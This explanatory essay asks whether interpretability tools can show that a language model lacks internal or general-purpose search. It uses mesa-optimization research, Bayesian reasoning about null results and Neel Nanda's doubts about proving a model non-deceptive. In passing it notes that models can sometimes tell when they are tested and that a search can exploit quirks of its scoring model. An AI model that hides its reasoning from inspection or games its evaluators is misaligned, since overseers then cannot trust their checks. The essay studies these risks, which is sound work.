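# Can Current Interpretability Show That a Language Model Contains No Internal Search?

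## Internal search and the tools used to look for it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, and a training algorithm then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions become good. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure by examining the numbers inside a network and changing some of them to see what happens to the output. One thing researchers look for is search, in which the network produces several possible answers or plans somewhere between input and output and picks one by some internal standard.

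Their findings so far are more modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that some Qwen-3 models represent a word such as *accountant* before they write it, and that this representation makes them write *an* rather than *a* in front of it. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report evidence of similar planning in 23 openly available models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. No study published by late 2026 appears to have shown a general-purpose optimizer inside a language model, meaning one search mechanism that the network applies to many kinds of problem and many goals. This is uncertain because the literature is large and the companies that train the biggest models may have unpublished findings. There are weaker claims, including the argument by several groups that language models run a small optimization procedure when they learn from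 examples in a prompt. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also states, in a list of limitations, that large trained models "appear to perform approximate, heuristic-driven search", in contrast with the exact algorithm that the paper analyses.

People disagree about what to conclude when experiments find no internal search. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, expect networks to learn a collection of rules that different contexts activate, and they think a separate mechanism for achieving arbitrary goals would take a lot of resources for training to build. On that view, researchers haven't found such a mechanism because it isn't there. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, are much more reluctant to draw conclusions from a negative result. An experiment meant to test whether a network proposes candidates can detect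 them only in a format that the chosen method picks up, and the network could easily be using a different one. The essay *clarifying mesa optimization* takes an intermediate position, predicting a messy mix of heuristics and bits of optimization, with no separate module to find.

The dispute matters because interpretability is partly meant to show what a model lacks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

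### What counts as internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that function. A trained network that fits this definition is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The training algorithm is also an optimizer, which searches over the network's weights, and its objective may differ from the mesa-optimizer's.

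This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on the results it gets. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for anything. A person searched for a good design, and the cap is the result of that search.

Internal search is computation inside a network that generates or compares candidate outputs, plans or strategies and selects among them by a criterion represented in the network. This definition is a little looser than the 2019 wording, because a criterion can be present in a network's numbers without being a function that a programmer would recognise. Four cases help to show what counts as internal search.

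An image classifier reduces an enormous variety of possible pictures to one label, and it ends with a score for every available label. NicholasKees and janus note that this looks like convergence on a small target, but does not seem to be what people are worried about. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that such networks are not, in general, performing optimization. A natural explanation is that the network computes each score directly from features of the picture, without ever proposing *cat* and checking that proposal against something. The same reasoning has to apply to language models, which finish every step with a score for every word in their vocabulary. If that alone were search, every language model would contain search and there would be nothing to investigate. *clarifying mesa optimization* raises a related objection, that the literal definition could include sparse linear regression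 or the ordinary attention mechanism, which scans a text and reweights its parts.

A conventional chess program lists legal moves, follows their consequences, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move with the best evaluation. It has candidates, a criterion and a selection that depends on the criterion. If someone replaces the evaluation function with one that rewards losing the queen, for example, the same search procedure will choose moves that lead to losing it.

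Someone could run the chess program on a million positions and store its moves in a lookup table. The table would play the stored positions exactly as the program does, but without any search, so observing the two systems on those positions could not tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". The two systems would differ on a new position, where the program could still find a move but the table would have no entry.

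Suppose a model has written a line of verse ending in *snow*, and its internal state now contains both *glow* and *crow* as possible endings for the next line. This counts as internal search if something in the network measures how well each word would suit the poem and the choice depends on that measurement. If the sound of *snow* activates both words and the model outputs the one with the stronger association, no search has taken place. Both mechanisms could produce the same poem, and finding both words inside the network would not show which mechanism was at work. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter the measure of fit while leaving both words in place, and see whether the choice reverses.

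The rhyme case also shows how little search the bare definition requires. NicholasKees and janus measure search in bits, where a process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates does $N$ bits of optimization. Choosing between two words is therefore one bit. A good deal of the argument in this area arises because some people are answering whether a network contains any internal search, while others are answering whether it contains a lot.

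The concept is still imprecise. Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on the podcast AXRP (2021), and according to the 2019 paper, it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model qualifies without a general and precise definition. It can also be unclear what the candidates in a search are. A person planning a long trip notices that any plan must include a flight and works from there, rather than listing complete itineraries and scoring them. NicholasKees and janus call this searching over constraints, and in chess it might mean searching among threats instead of moves. If a network searched this way, a researcher who looked only for candidate moves inside it would find none.

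### Heuristics, plans, look-ahead and written-out search

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the input towards an output without comparing alternatives. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on the game does not favor search. Heuristics can also be complex and very good. *clarifying mesa optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She probably doesn't examine a tree of variations, but years of examining such trees have shaped the rules she applies, so her move approximates what a search would find.

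Training can therefore do the searching itself and store the results as heuristics, or it can produce a network that searches when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues sketch which of these pays better. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, and it costs $f(x)$ of them to build a network that can do $x$ bits of search at run time. Training must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations, while the network can aim its full $x$ bits at whichever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

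$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If each additional bit of run-time search takes more effort to build than the last, the best $x$ is where the effort for one more bit reaches $N$. Training should therefore produce more run-time search in more varied environments. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. They also note that a network's limited computation caps $x$, and they suspect that any penalty on running time pushes training back towards heuristics. Language models train on text, which is about as varied as a training environment gets and so favours search, but the strict limit on computation per word works against it.

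Latent planning is easier to demonstrate than search and is easily mistaken for it. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans latently if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a specific later word or concept, and that representation also shapes the text in between so that the later word fits. The *accountant* case meets both conditions. But it involves only one planned word, and the definition doesn't require the model to consider alternatives or have a standard for choosing among them, so a network could arrive at its plan by association alone.

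In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied models on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. They found that the models preserve information about unused correct continuations, and that how far ahead the models plan depends on the task. Preserved alternatives are one ingredient of internal search, but it is still unclear whether the network compares them by any criterion or whether they are just left over after the strongest continuation is selected.

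Look-ahead along one line of play also has only part of what search requires. A chess network might represent its own next move, the likely reply and its move after that, and use the third to choose the first. It would be computing consequences, which an ordinary heuristic does not do, but if it followed only one line, it would not compare alternatives. There is mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network, and whether that look-ahead amounts to search depends on whether the network compares multiple lines.

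Models can also search in the text they write. Many current models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and it may well contain several approaches, an assessment of each and a decision. This is search by any reasonable standard, and anyone can see it by reading the text. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, can do this. Twelve layers are enough to implement several standard tree-search policies exactly, provided that the input records the states visited so far as a sequence of tokens. Each step then only has to select the next state from that record. Internal search would instead happen between one token and the next, where there is no text to read.

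### Why general-purpose search is the stronger claim

General-purpose search is internal search in which one mechanism handles many kinds of problems and goals. NicholasKees and janus call such a search retargetable, because it would have to take its target as an input instead of having one built in. The network should then contain machinery that supplies targets and machinery that works on whatever target it receives. They say the search would also have to simplify unfamiliar problems at run time by finding structure in them and breaking them into parts.

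This is the version that worries safety researchers. Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, because such a system could pursue its objective competently in situations its training never covered, which a mechanism for picking rhymes could not do. Belrose and Pope doubt that even an explicit inner search would lead to this. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and carries out the plan with the lowest score. This system plainly contains search, but they argue that, with enough candidates, it would choose plans that exploit quirks of the scoring model, such as endlessly cleaning the surgical room, and would not start blackmailing administrators. Their argument is about the consequences of search, not whether a model contains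 it.

Even many examples of narrow planning would not establish the general claim, because each could come from a separate mechanism. Training on a great deal of verse could have produced a mechanism that only plans rhymes, and the same model might plan routes with a second mechanism that shares no parts with the first. One tree-search algorithm could play both chess and Go, but *clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that GPT-3 would use different internal circuits for the two games. To support the general claim, researchers would have to show that the same components select moves in both games.

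The best-developed case for a learned optimizer in transformers comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), earlier researchers hand-built a single attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on a squared error, then found that ordinary training can produce the same weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which each additional layer performs another step. In a comment on *clarifying mesa optimization*, a reader cites 12-layer transformers that learned small neural networks from examples in the prompt, about as accurately as 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples would have. The essay's reply treats the evidence as an initial hypothesis.

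Even on a generous reading, the claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent describes a specific kind of optimization, one that reduces prediction error on the examples in the prompt. Much of the cleanest evidence comes from transformers that researchers trained only on regression problems. Some researchers have extended the claim to pretrained GPT-style models, but competing explanations are that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, or that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. It is also unclear whether gradient descent counts as search. It improves one candidate step by step, and NicholasKees and janus list it among the processes on which people disagree.

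### The tools, on one example

A model might continue the prompt *The person who checks a firm's books is* with *an accountant*. This made-up example has the same structure as the case in Hanna and Ameisen. The model has to produce *an* before *accountant*, so information about the later word may already influence its choice of *an*.

**The forward pass.** The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a fixed number of layers, and one such run from input to next token is a forward pass. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving out some scaling, Barez and colleagues write the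 total after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention block has added its part. At the end the model converts the total at the last position, above the word *is*, into a score for every possible next token. Here *an* gets the top score. The model appends *an* to the text and runs another forward pass, which yields *accountant*.

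A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no loop, so a network that needs the same subroutine twice must learn it twice, in different layers. NicholasKees and janus think this rules out algorithms that list and evaluate many states one after another. It does not rule out looking ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* concerns transformers that explore a graph move by move, and it gives a construction in which each additional layer doubles the distance over which the network can test what is reachable before it moves. Ten more layers would multiply that distance by about a thousand. This construction is theoretical, though, and the proof that training can find the mechanism covers only the simpler two-layer version, on a specially symmetric set of training problems.

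**Activations and features.** An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position, a vector with perhaps several thousand entries. Halfway through the model, the activation at the token *is* would contain whatever the model has computed about firms, books and the next word. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. If there is a feature for *accountant*, its strength at that position should be high for this prompt and near zero for most others, and changing its strength should change the model's output.

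Many of the tools depend on the assumption that activations are roughly sums of such directions, each multiplied by a strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite representations that are not linear in this way. They add that a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

**Superposition.** Each entry in the vector is the output of one artificial neuron, and it usually doesn't stand for a single concept. One neuron may respond to accountants, a programming keyword and Portuguese place names. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles.

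Superposition can be illustrated in two dimensions by three arrows drawn from one point, 120 degrees apart, each standing for a concept. When the first concept is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5, a false signal that the network can suppress with a threshold at zero. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, because the readings interfere when two do. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons respond to several concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

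**Sparse dictionaries.** If superposition is right, someone who wants the features has to unmix them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activations of the first network. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$, often far more than the activation has dimensions, and tries to rebuild each activation $h$ from a handful of them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

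In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty on the strengths $a_i$, which forces most of them to zero. On the example prompt, perhaps fifty entries out of tens of thousands are active above *is*. A researcher looks at the other texts on which each entry activates and labels it, for example as *finance*, *job title* or, with luck, *accountant*. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for the MLP blocks of several layers at once. The term "sparse dictionary" covers all of these. The rebuilt activation never quite equals the original, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features such methods extract may have no causal role or may be illusory.

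**Circuits.** A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In the example, it might run from features for *firm* and *books*, through a feature for *accountant*, to a component that raises the score of *an*. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP blocks that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset of prompts. Others trace which features influenced which on one prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, here *an*. According to Barez and colleagues, summarising a computation that unfolds over many tokens is still hard, and a long search might be such a computation.

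A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, researchers could collect the activation at the word *is* from a few thousand sentences, half of which continue with *accountant*, and train a probe to tell the halves apart. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), readings of this general kind captured part of the variation in tokens that two models had not yet generated. On one task, that share fell sharply for more distant tokens, but as relevant context accumulated it rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1.0 for a Qwen model.

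Figures like these show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus discuss a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero. The probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with king safety, and there is no obvious way to tell from the probe alone.

Researchers use **activation patching** to find out what information the network uses. They run the model on a second prompt, *The person who flies the plane is*, which leads to *a pilot*, and save its activations. Then they run the first prompt again and, at one layer and position, replace the activation with the saved one. If the model now writes *a* instead of *an*, that activation carried information the choice depended on. Repeating this layer by layer shows where that information is.

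When nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. The activation may be irrelevant, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Later components also sometimes compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled, which researchers call the hydra effect.

**Steering.** A researcher can add or subtract a single feature's direction instead of importing a whole activation. Subtracting *accountant* and adding *pilot* above *is* should change the next word from *an* to *a*, and the word after that from *accountant* to *pilot*. Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards chosen words in ordinary prose and elicited some planning, with more in larger models. Successful steering is good evidence that a direction matters, but it does not show that the model represents the concept only through that direction. For example, Barez and colleagues note that one known direction can make a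 model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but the model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has identified.

To demonstrate internal search on the accountant prompt, an experimenter would need to combine several of these tools. *Bookkeeper* also fits the sentence, but it takes *a* instead of *an*. Using the dictionary or the probe, the experimenter would have to find both words represented at the token *is*, along with some quantity that tracks how well each one fits. Patching or steering that quantity should then change the choice from *an* to *a* while both words stay represented. To demonstrate general-purpose search, the experimenter would also have to show that the same components make the selection when the prompt is a chess position or a travel plan.

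## How much a failure to find something can show

No published experiment appears to have met that last requirement. How far should this lower the estimate that language models contain general-purpose search? Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, so the popular answer that it shouldn't lower the estimate at all is wrong if taken literally, though people have a good reason for repeating it.

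Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to a dispute among Victorian geologists over boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had put them there. Henry Howorth, who thought Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, asked where the terminal moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its furthest point. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some of his colleagues believed the sea had once covered the land and drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that a sea would have left traces all over the country, and people had found very few.

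Both arguments can be right. A missing trace counts against a hypothesis to the extent that the trace would probably exist, and someone would probably have found it, if the hypothesis were true. People could easily miss one moraine, but not the marks of a whole sea. Brewer recounts that the philosopher Elliott Sober put this in terms of probability in 2009. In Sober's account, failing to find evidence that a hypothesis predicts lowers the hypothesis's probability, but the drop is small enough to ignore if there was little chance of finding the evidence anyway.

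### The calculation

Let $S$ be the claim that search is present and $N$ a null result, meaning that researchers looked and did not find it. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid N)}{P(\text{not }S\mid N)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(N\mid S)}{P(N\mid \text{not }S)}.$$

The odds of search after a null result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of a null result if search is present, $P(N\mid S)$, and divided by the probability of a null result if search is absent. An investigation's sensitivity is its chance of finding search that is present, so $P(N\mid S)$ is one minus the sensitivity.

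These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that someone thinks search has a 30% chance of being present (odds of 3 to 7), and that researchers never report search where there is none. A study with 10% sensitivity would detect search 10% of the time when it is present. If that study finds nothing, the odds become 2.7 to 7 and the probability falls to 27.8%. If the study had 90% sensitivity, the odds would become 0.3 to 7 and the probability would fall to 4.1%, even though the two studies might report their results in the same words.

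Statisticians treat this as a question of power, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect of some assumed size. A study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows how ignoring power can mislead, by reanalysing 15 effects from a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had treated all 15 as null results in the original studies, and it counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant. But both studies ruled out an effect larger than a generous margin in only 4 of the 15 pairs.

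They also computed Bayes factors for the null hypothesis, which measure how many times as probable the data are if the effect is absent than if it is present. This is the inverse of the last ratio in the formula. By convention, a factor of 3 is substantial evidence and 10 is strong. Only one pair reached 3 in both studies. In the made-up example, the study with 90% sensitivity gives a factor of 10 and the study with 10% sensitivity gives 1.1.

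Counting null results rewards weak studies. Pawel and colleagues point out that a researcher can nearly always replicate a null result by using a tiny sample. Similarly, an interpretability tool that could never detect search would give a null result on every network.

The assumption of no false alarms is borrowed from animal health, where officials must decide whether a region is free of an infection that no test has detected. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that investigators follow up each positive test until they confirm it or show it was false. Researchers would probably do something similar if a group announced that it had found a general-purpose optimizer in a language model. The assumption also matters less when the method is more sensitive. If 10% of networks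 without search produced a false alarm, a null result at 90% sensitivity would leave a 4.5% chance of search instead of 4.1%. At 10% sensitivity, the chance would stay at 30%, because the method would report search equally often whether or not it was there.

The conclusion also depends on the prior probability that the model contains internal search. Two people who start at 5% and 70% would end at 4.5% and 67.7% after a null result from a method with 10% sensitivity, so they would disagree almost as much as before. With 90% sensitivity, they would end at 0.5% and 18.9%. Belrose and Pope's argument that a separate search mechanism would be hard for training to build supports a low prior. The argument could be correct, but a conclusion that comes mostly from the prior shouldn't be credited to the null result.

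### Twenty weak studies

Null results from many studies can add up. If twenty studies each have 10% sensitivity and their misses are independent, the chance that all twenty miss a search that is present is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Twenty null results would then lower a 30% prior probability of search to about 5%, nearly as low as a single null result from a study with 90% sensitivity would.

That result depends mostly on the studies being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all twenty share a blind spot that would prevent them from finding the search, however careful the researchers were. Without the blind spot, each study still has an independent 90% chance of missing it. The chance that all twenty miss the search is then $0.5 + 0.5\times 0.9^{20}$, or about 56%, and the probability of search is still about 19% after twenty null results.

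| Illustrative evidence, starting from 30% | Chance of only null results if search is present | Probability of search afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One study, 10% sensitivity | 90% | 27.8% |
| One study, 90% sensitivity | 10% | 4.1% |
| Twenty studies, 10% each, independent misses | 12% | 5.0% |
| Twenty studies, 50% chance of a common blind spot | 56% | 19.4% |
| Those twenty, plus twenty more with the same possible blind spot | 51% | 17.9% |
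| Those twenty, plus one study at 50% sensitivity that avoids the blind spot | 28% | 10.7% |

Doubling the number of studies hardly helps when they can all fail for the same reason. Even an unlimited number would leave a 17.6% probability of search, because more studies don't reduce the 50% chance that they all share a blind spot. That possibility also lowers each study's average sensitivity to 5%, but raising the average back to 10% by making the studies more sensitive in the case without a blind spot only lowers the probability of search from 19.4% to 17.8%. A single moderately good study that would fail for a different reason lowers it far more.

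Interpretability researchers could share blind spots of this kind. If many groups rely on sparse dictionaries, they will all miss candidates that a network stores in a form such dictionaries reconstruct badly. Better tools may not help if everyone looks for candidate moves in a network that searches over constraints, a possibility that NicholasKees and janus raise. Epidemiologists try to avoid the problem by drawing on surveys that differ. For example, *Combining information from surveys of several species* combines negative results from up to five animal populations to estimate the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a tapeworm. The method treats the parts of the surveillance system as independent, which is more plausible for tests on different animals than for twenty analyses that use the same kind of dictionary.

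### Five conditions for finding search

Sensitivity is easier to argue about when it is split into the conditions that must hold than when it is guessed as a single number. A study that uses sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing has roughly five such conditions.

1. The researchers examined the right model. If search appears only in the largest models, work on small ones will not find it.
2. The prompt set the search going. A model that searches when it chooses a chess move may complete *The person who checks a firm's books is* by association alone.
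3. The dictionary captured the activations involved, including whatever represents the candidates and how good they are.
4. The tracing captured the interactions between them. A researcher could see *accountant* and *bookkeeper* both active and still miss the step that compares them.
5. Somebody recognised the result as search. The parts may all be in the graph under labels like *job titles* and *formal tone*, and a researcher who is studying grammar may have no reason to look further.

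Write $M$, $T$, $D$, $I$ and $R$ for these five conditions, and assume throughout that search exists. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}=P(M)\,P(T\mid M)\,P(D\mid M,T)\,P(I\mid M,T,D)\,P(R\mid M,T,D,I).$$

Animal health researchers do the same thing with scenario trees, which are diagrams of every route by which surveillance could detect an infected animal. *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza* describes how such a tree assigns a conditional probability to each step. In *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, which concerns tuberculosis in cattle, the probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its branches, and the sensitivity of the system is the sum of the probabilities of all routes that end in detection. Summing over routes is relevant here too, because dictionaries are only one route. A probe or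 a patching experiment doesn't depend on the third and fourth conditions, but the researcher has to guess beforehand what to look for and where.

Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that half of all prompts trigger the search and that a dictionary works well on half of all prompts. Multiplying the two gives 25% as the share of prompts where both happen. But the true share is zero if the search runs only on long puzzles and the dictionary works well only on short factual sentences, and it is 50% if the two halves coincide. An average measured on ordinary text, even an accurate one, may therefore be the wrong number to use in the chain. The right number is how well the dictionary does on the activations that carry the search, in a model that has it and on prompts that trigger it. Researchers can't measure that directly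 without having found the search, so they have to estimate it from networks where they already know the answer.

Because sensitivity is the product of the conditions' probabilities, it can't exceed the smallest of them. With four conditions at 90% and one at 5%, sensitivity is 3.3%, and a null result lowers the 30% prior only to 29.3%. Raising the four strong conditions to 100% would increase sensitivity only to 5%, whereas raising the weak one to 50% would increase it to 33%. Even if all five conditions were at 90%, sensitivity would be only 59%. To reach the 90% sensitivity that reduced the prior to 4.1%, each of the five would have to hold about 98% of the time.

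### Sensitivity to what?

These numbers can't be interpreted until someone specifies what kind of search the study was supposed to detect. Pawel and colleagues make a similar point about Bayes factors, which depend on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis. Researchers who assume different effect sizes get different answers from the same data, so they want subject experts to choose the effect size before the data are collected. In animal health, the equivalent choice is the design prevalence, the minimum share of animals assumed to be infected if the disease is present at all.

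For a language model, one could specify the share of prompts on which search runs. If that share is $\pi$ and a researcher examines $n$ randomly chosen prompts with a method that never misses, the chance of seeing no search is

$$(1-\pi)^n.$$

A test of 100 prompts would have less than a 1% chance of missing search that runs on 5% of prompts, but about a 90% chance of missing search that runs on one prompt in a thousand. Detecting the rarer search with 95% probability would take about 3,000 prompts. If the method recognised search on only a tenth of the prompts where it ran, that number would rise to about 30,000, even assuming that each miss was independent.

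Interpretability researchers could concentrate their tests on problems that seem hard to solve by association, just as Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the groups of animals most likely to be infected. A null result on a hundred unfamiliar planning puzzles that the model solved without writing out any reasoning would be much better evidence than one on a hundred ordinary sentences, but it would still be weak evidence about whether the model uses search for other tasks.

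The same choice affects how to interpret the evidence on narrow planning. A study that looked only at verse might have a good chance of finding a mechanism that chooses between two rhymes, but almost no chance of finding a single mechanism that serves chess, travel and verse. Its null result would then be strong evidence against rhyme search and very weak evidence against general-purpose search. But a general mechanism could instead be easier to find than a specialised one, because it would be active on many kinds of prompt.

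### Treating the null result as real

Brewer argues for taking missing evidence seriously even when nobody had a high chance of finding any, using a dispute about when tectonic plates began to move. Blueschist, a rock that many geologists think forms only where one plate slides beneath another, is missing from rocks older than about a billion years. Robert Stern infers that plates were not moving in this way just before then. Other geologists reply that the rock eroded, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that plate movement in those conditions didn't produce blueschist at all.

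Evidence from so long ago is usually unlikely to survive, so on Sober's account its absence should usually count for little. Brewer argues that geologists should still treat the absence as real for research purposes, because this makes them examine the assumptions that connect the hypothesis to the evidence. Stern, for instance, tests whether the evidence would have survived by comparing different kinds of rock. Stern argues that erosion would have affected them differently, yet the amounts of several of them rise and fall together.

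This is sensible advice about how to do research, but adopting "there is no search" as a working hypothesis doesn't change the probability that it is true, though the investigations that follow might. Each of the five conditions is an assumption we can check, for example by running a tool on a network known to contain search and seeing which condition fails. If the tool finds the search, its earlier null results become somewhat stronger evidence against search, provided that the test network resembles the ones of interest.

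### Proving a negative

Repeated null results of the same type can lower the probability that something is present, but they can't establish that it is absent. Meletis and colleagues say that certainty that a disease is absent would require testing every animal with a test that never errs. No such test exists, and nobody can test the entire population at once. European rules now reflect this for classical scrapie, a sheep disease that has a long incubation period and can't be detected by any test in a living animal. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2013 regulation replaced the status of "free" from the disease with "negligible risk".

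We can sometimes show that a system doesn't search from what its design allows it to compute, without relying on a failed attempt to find search. A lookup table of chess moves doesn't search, because it only retrieves stored moves. Similarly, a forward pass has a fixed depth, so it can't run algorithms that need more successive steps than there are layers. For a large language model, these arguments rule out some forms of search but leave many others possible.

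In 2025, Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, was pessimistic that interpretability could show that an advanced model is not deceptive. Most of his reasoning applies equally to search. He argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but that it seems extremely hard to show rigorously that a type of circuit is absent, because they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He expects interpretability to be more useful for showing that a model is misaligned, and thinks that failing to show this is little evidence that the model is aligned.

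If the model contained a search that was equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of finding that search would equal the share of the model that researchers understood. Starting from an illustrative 30% probability that the model contains a search, understanding 90% of the model and finding nothing would lower that probability to 4.1%. Understanding 99% would lower it to 0.4%, and 99.99% to about 1 in 23,000. But it is doubtful that a search is equally likely to be anywhere, and it isn't clear what "share of a model" should mean. Researchers could count parameters, variation in activations or behaviours, and get three different percentages. A mechanism could matter a great deal while taking up very little of the model by any of these measures.

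Nanda thinks that models contain some clean, interpretable structure and a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, though he says he can't be sure. If he is right and the same holds for search, researchers who understood the clean part would have a better chance of finding it than the raw percentage suggests. If search in language models is instead the mess of heuristics and partial optimization that *clarifying mesa optimization* predicts, much of it would be in the tail, which researchers would understand last. One reader suggested in response to Nanda that people could run only the part of a model they understand.

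Nanda also disputes the argument that interpretability detects deception more reliably than behavioural testing. The usual reasoning is that a deceptive model could produce whatever outputs its evaluators wanted, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda used to expect highly reliable safeguards from interpretability for this reason. He now thinks this reasoning applies a stricter standard to black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, than to interpretability. Behavioural tests have serious problems; for example, models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. But interpretability also has serious problems, such as superposition and the errors of current tools, and he doesn't think these are qualitatively easier to solve.

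He concludes that people should use both interpretability and behavioural testing. Interpretability is worth having even if it is no more accurate than behavioural testing, as long as it provides some information and makes different errors. The calculation with the common blind spot supports him, since one study with a different weakness provided more evidence than twenty that shared the same one. He is less sure of his prediction that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, and he does not feel able to reason about what very large numbers of automated researchers might discover.

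## Which models and prompts have been examined

The first two of the five conditions for finding search are that researchers examine a model that searches and give it a prompt that triggers the search. They choose the model and the prompt before they run any tool.

Much of the detailed work on circuits still uses GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it completes one kind of sentence, and other researchers have repeatedly re-examined their circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits in several models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency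 in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Two papers from Anthropic examine the internals of much larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce.

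| Models | Prompts | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Template sentences with two names | How the model picks the right name (Wang and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 small and XL, Pythia-160M and 2.8B | Names, subject–verb agreement, number comparison | How stable circuits are (Wu and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Names, contents of boxes, addition, repeated sequences | Whether one task has one circuit (Rai and colleagues) |
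| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | Requests to rate or classify sentences | Why a model's judgements vary with the format (*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*) |
| Qwen-3 models; 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters | Text in which a later word constrains earlier ones | Whether models plan latently (Hanna and Ameisen; Maar and colleagues) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6; one case from Mythos Preview | Ordinary text, transcripts from safety audits | What an activation contains (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
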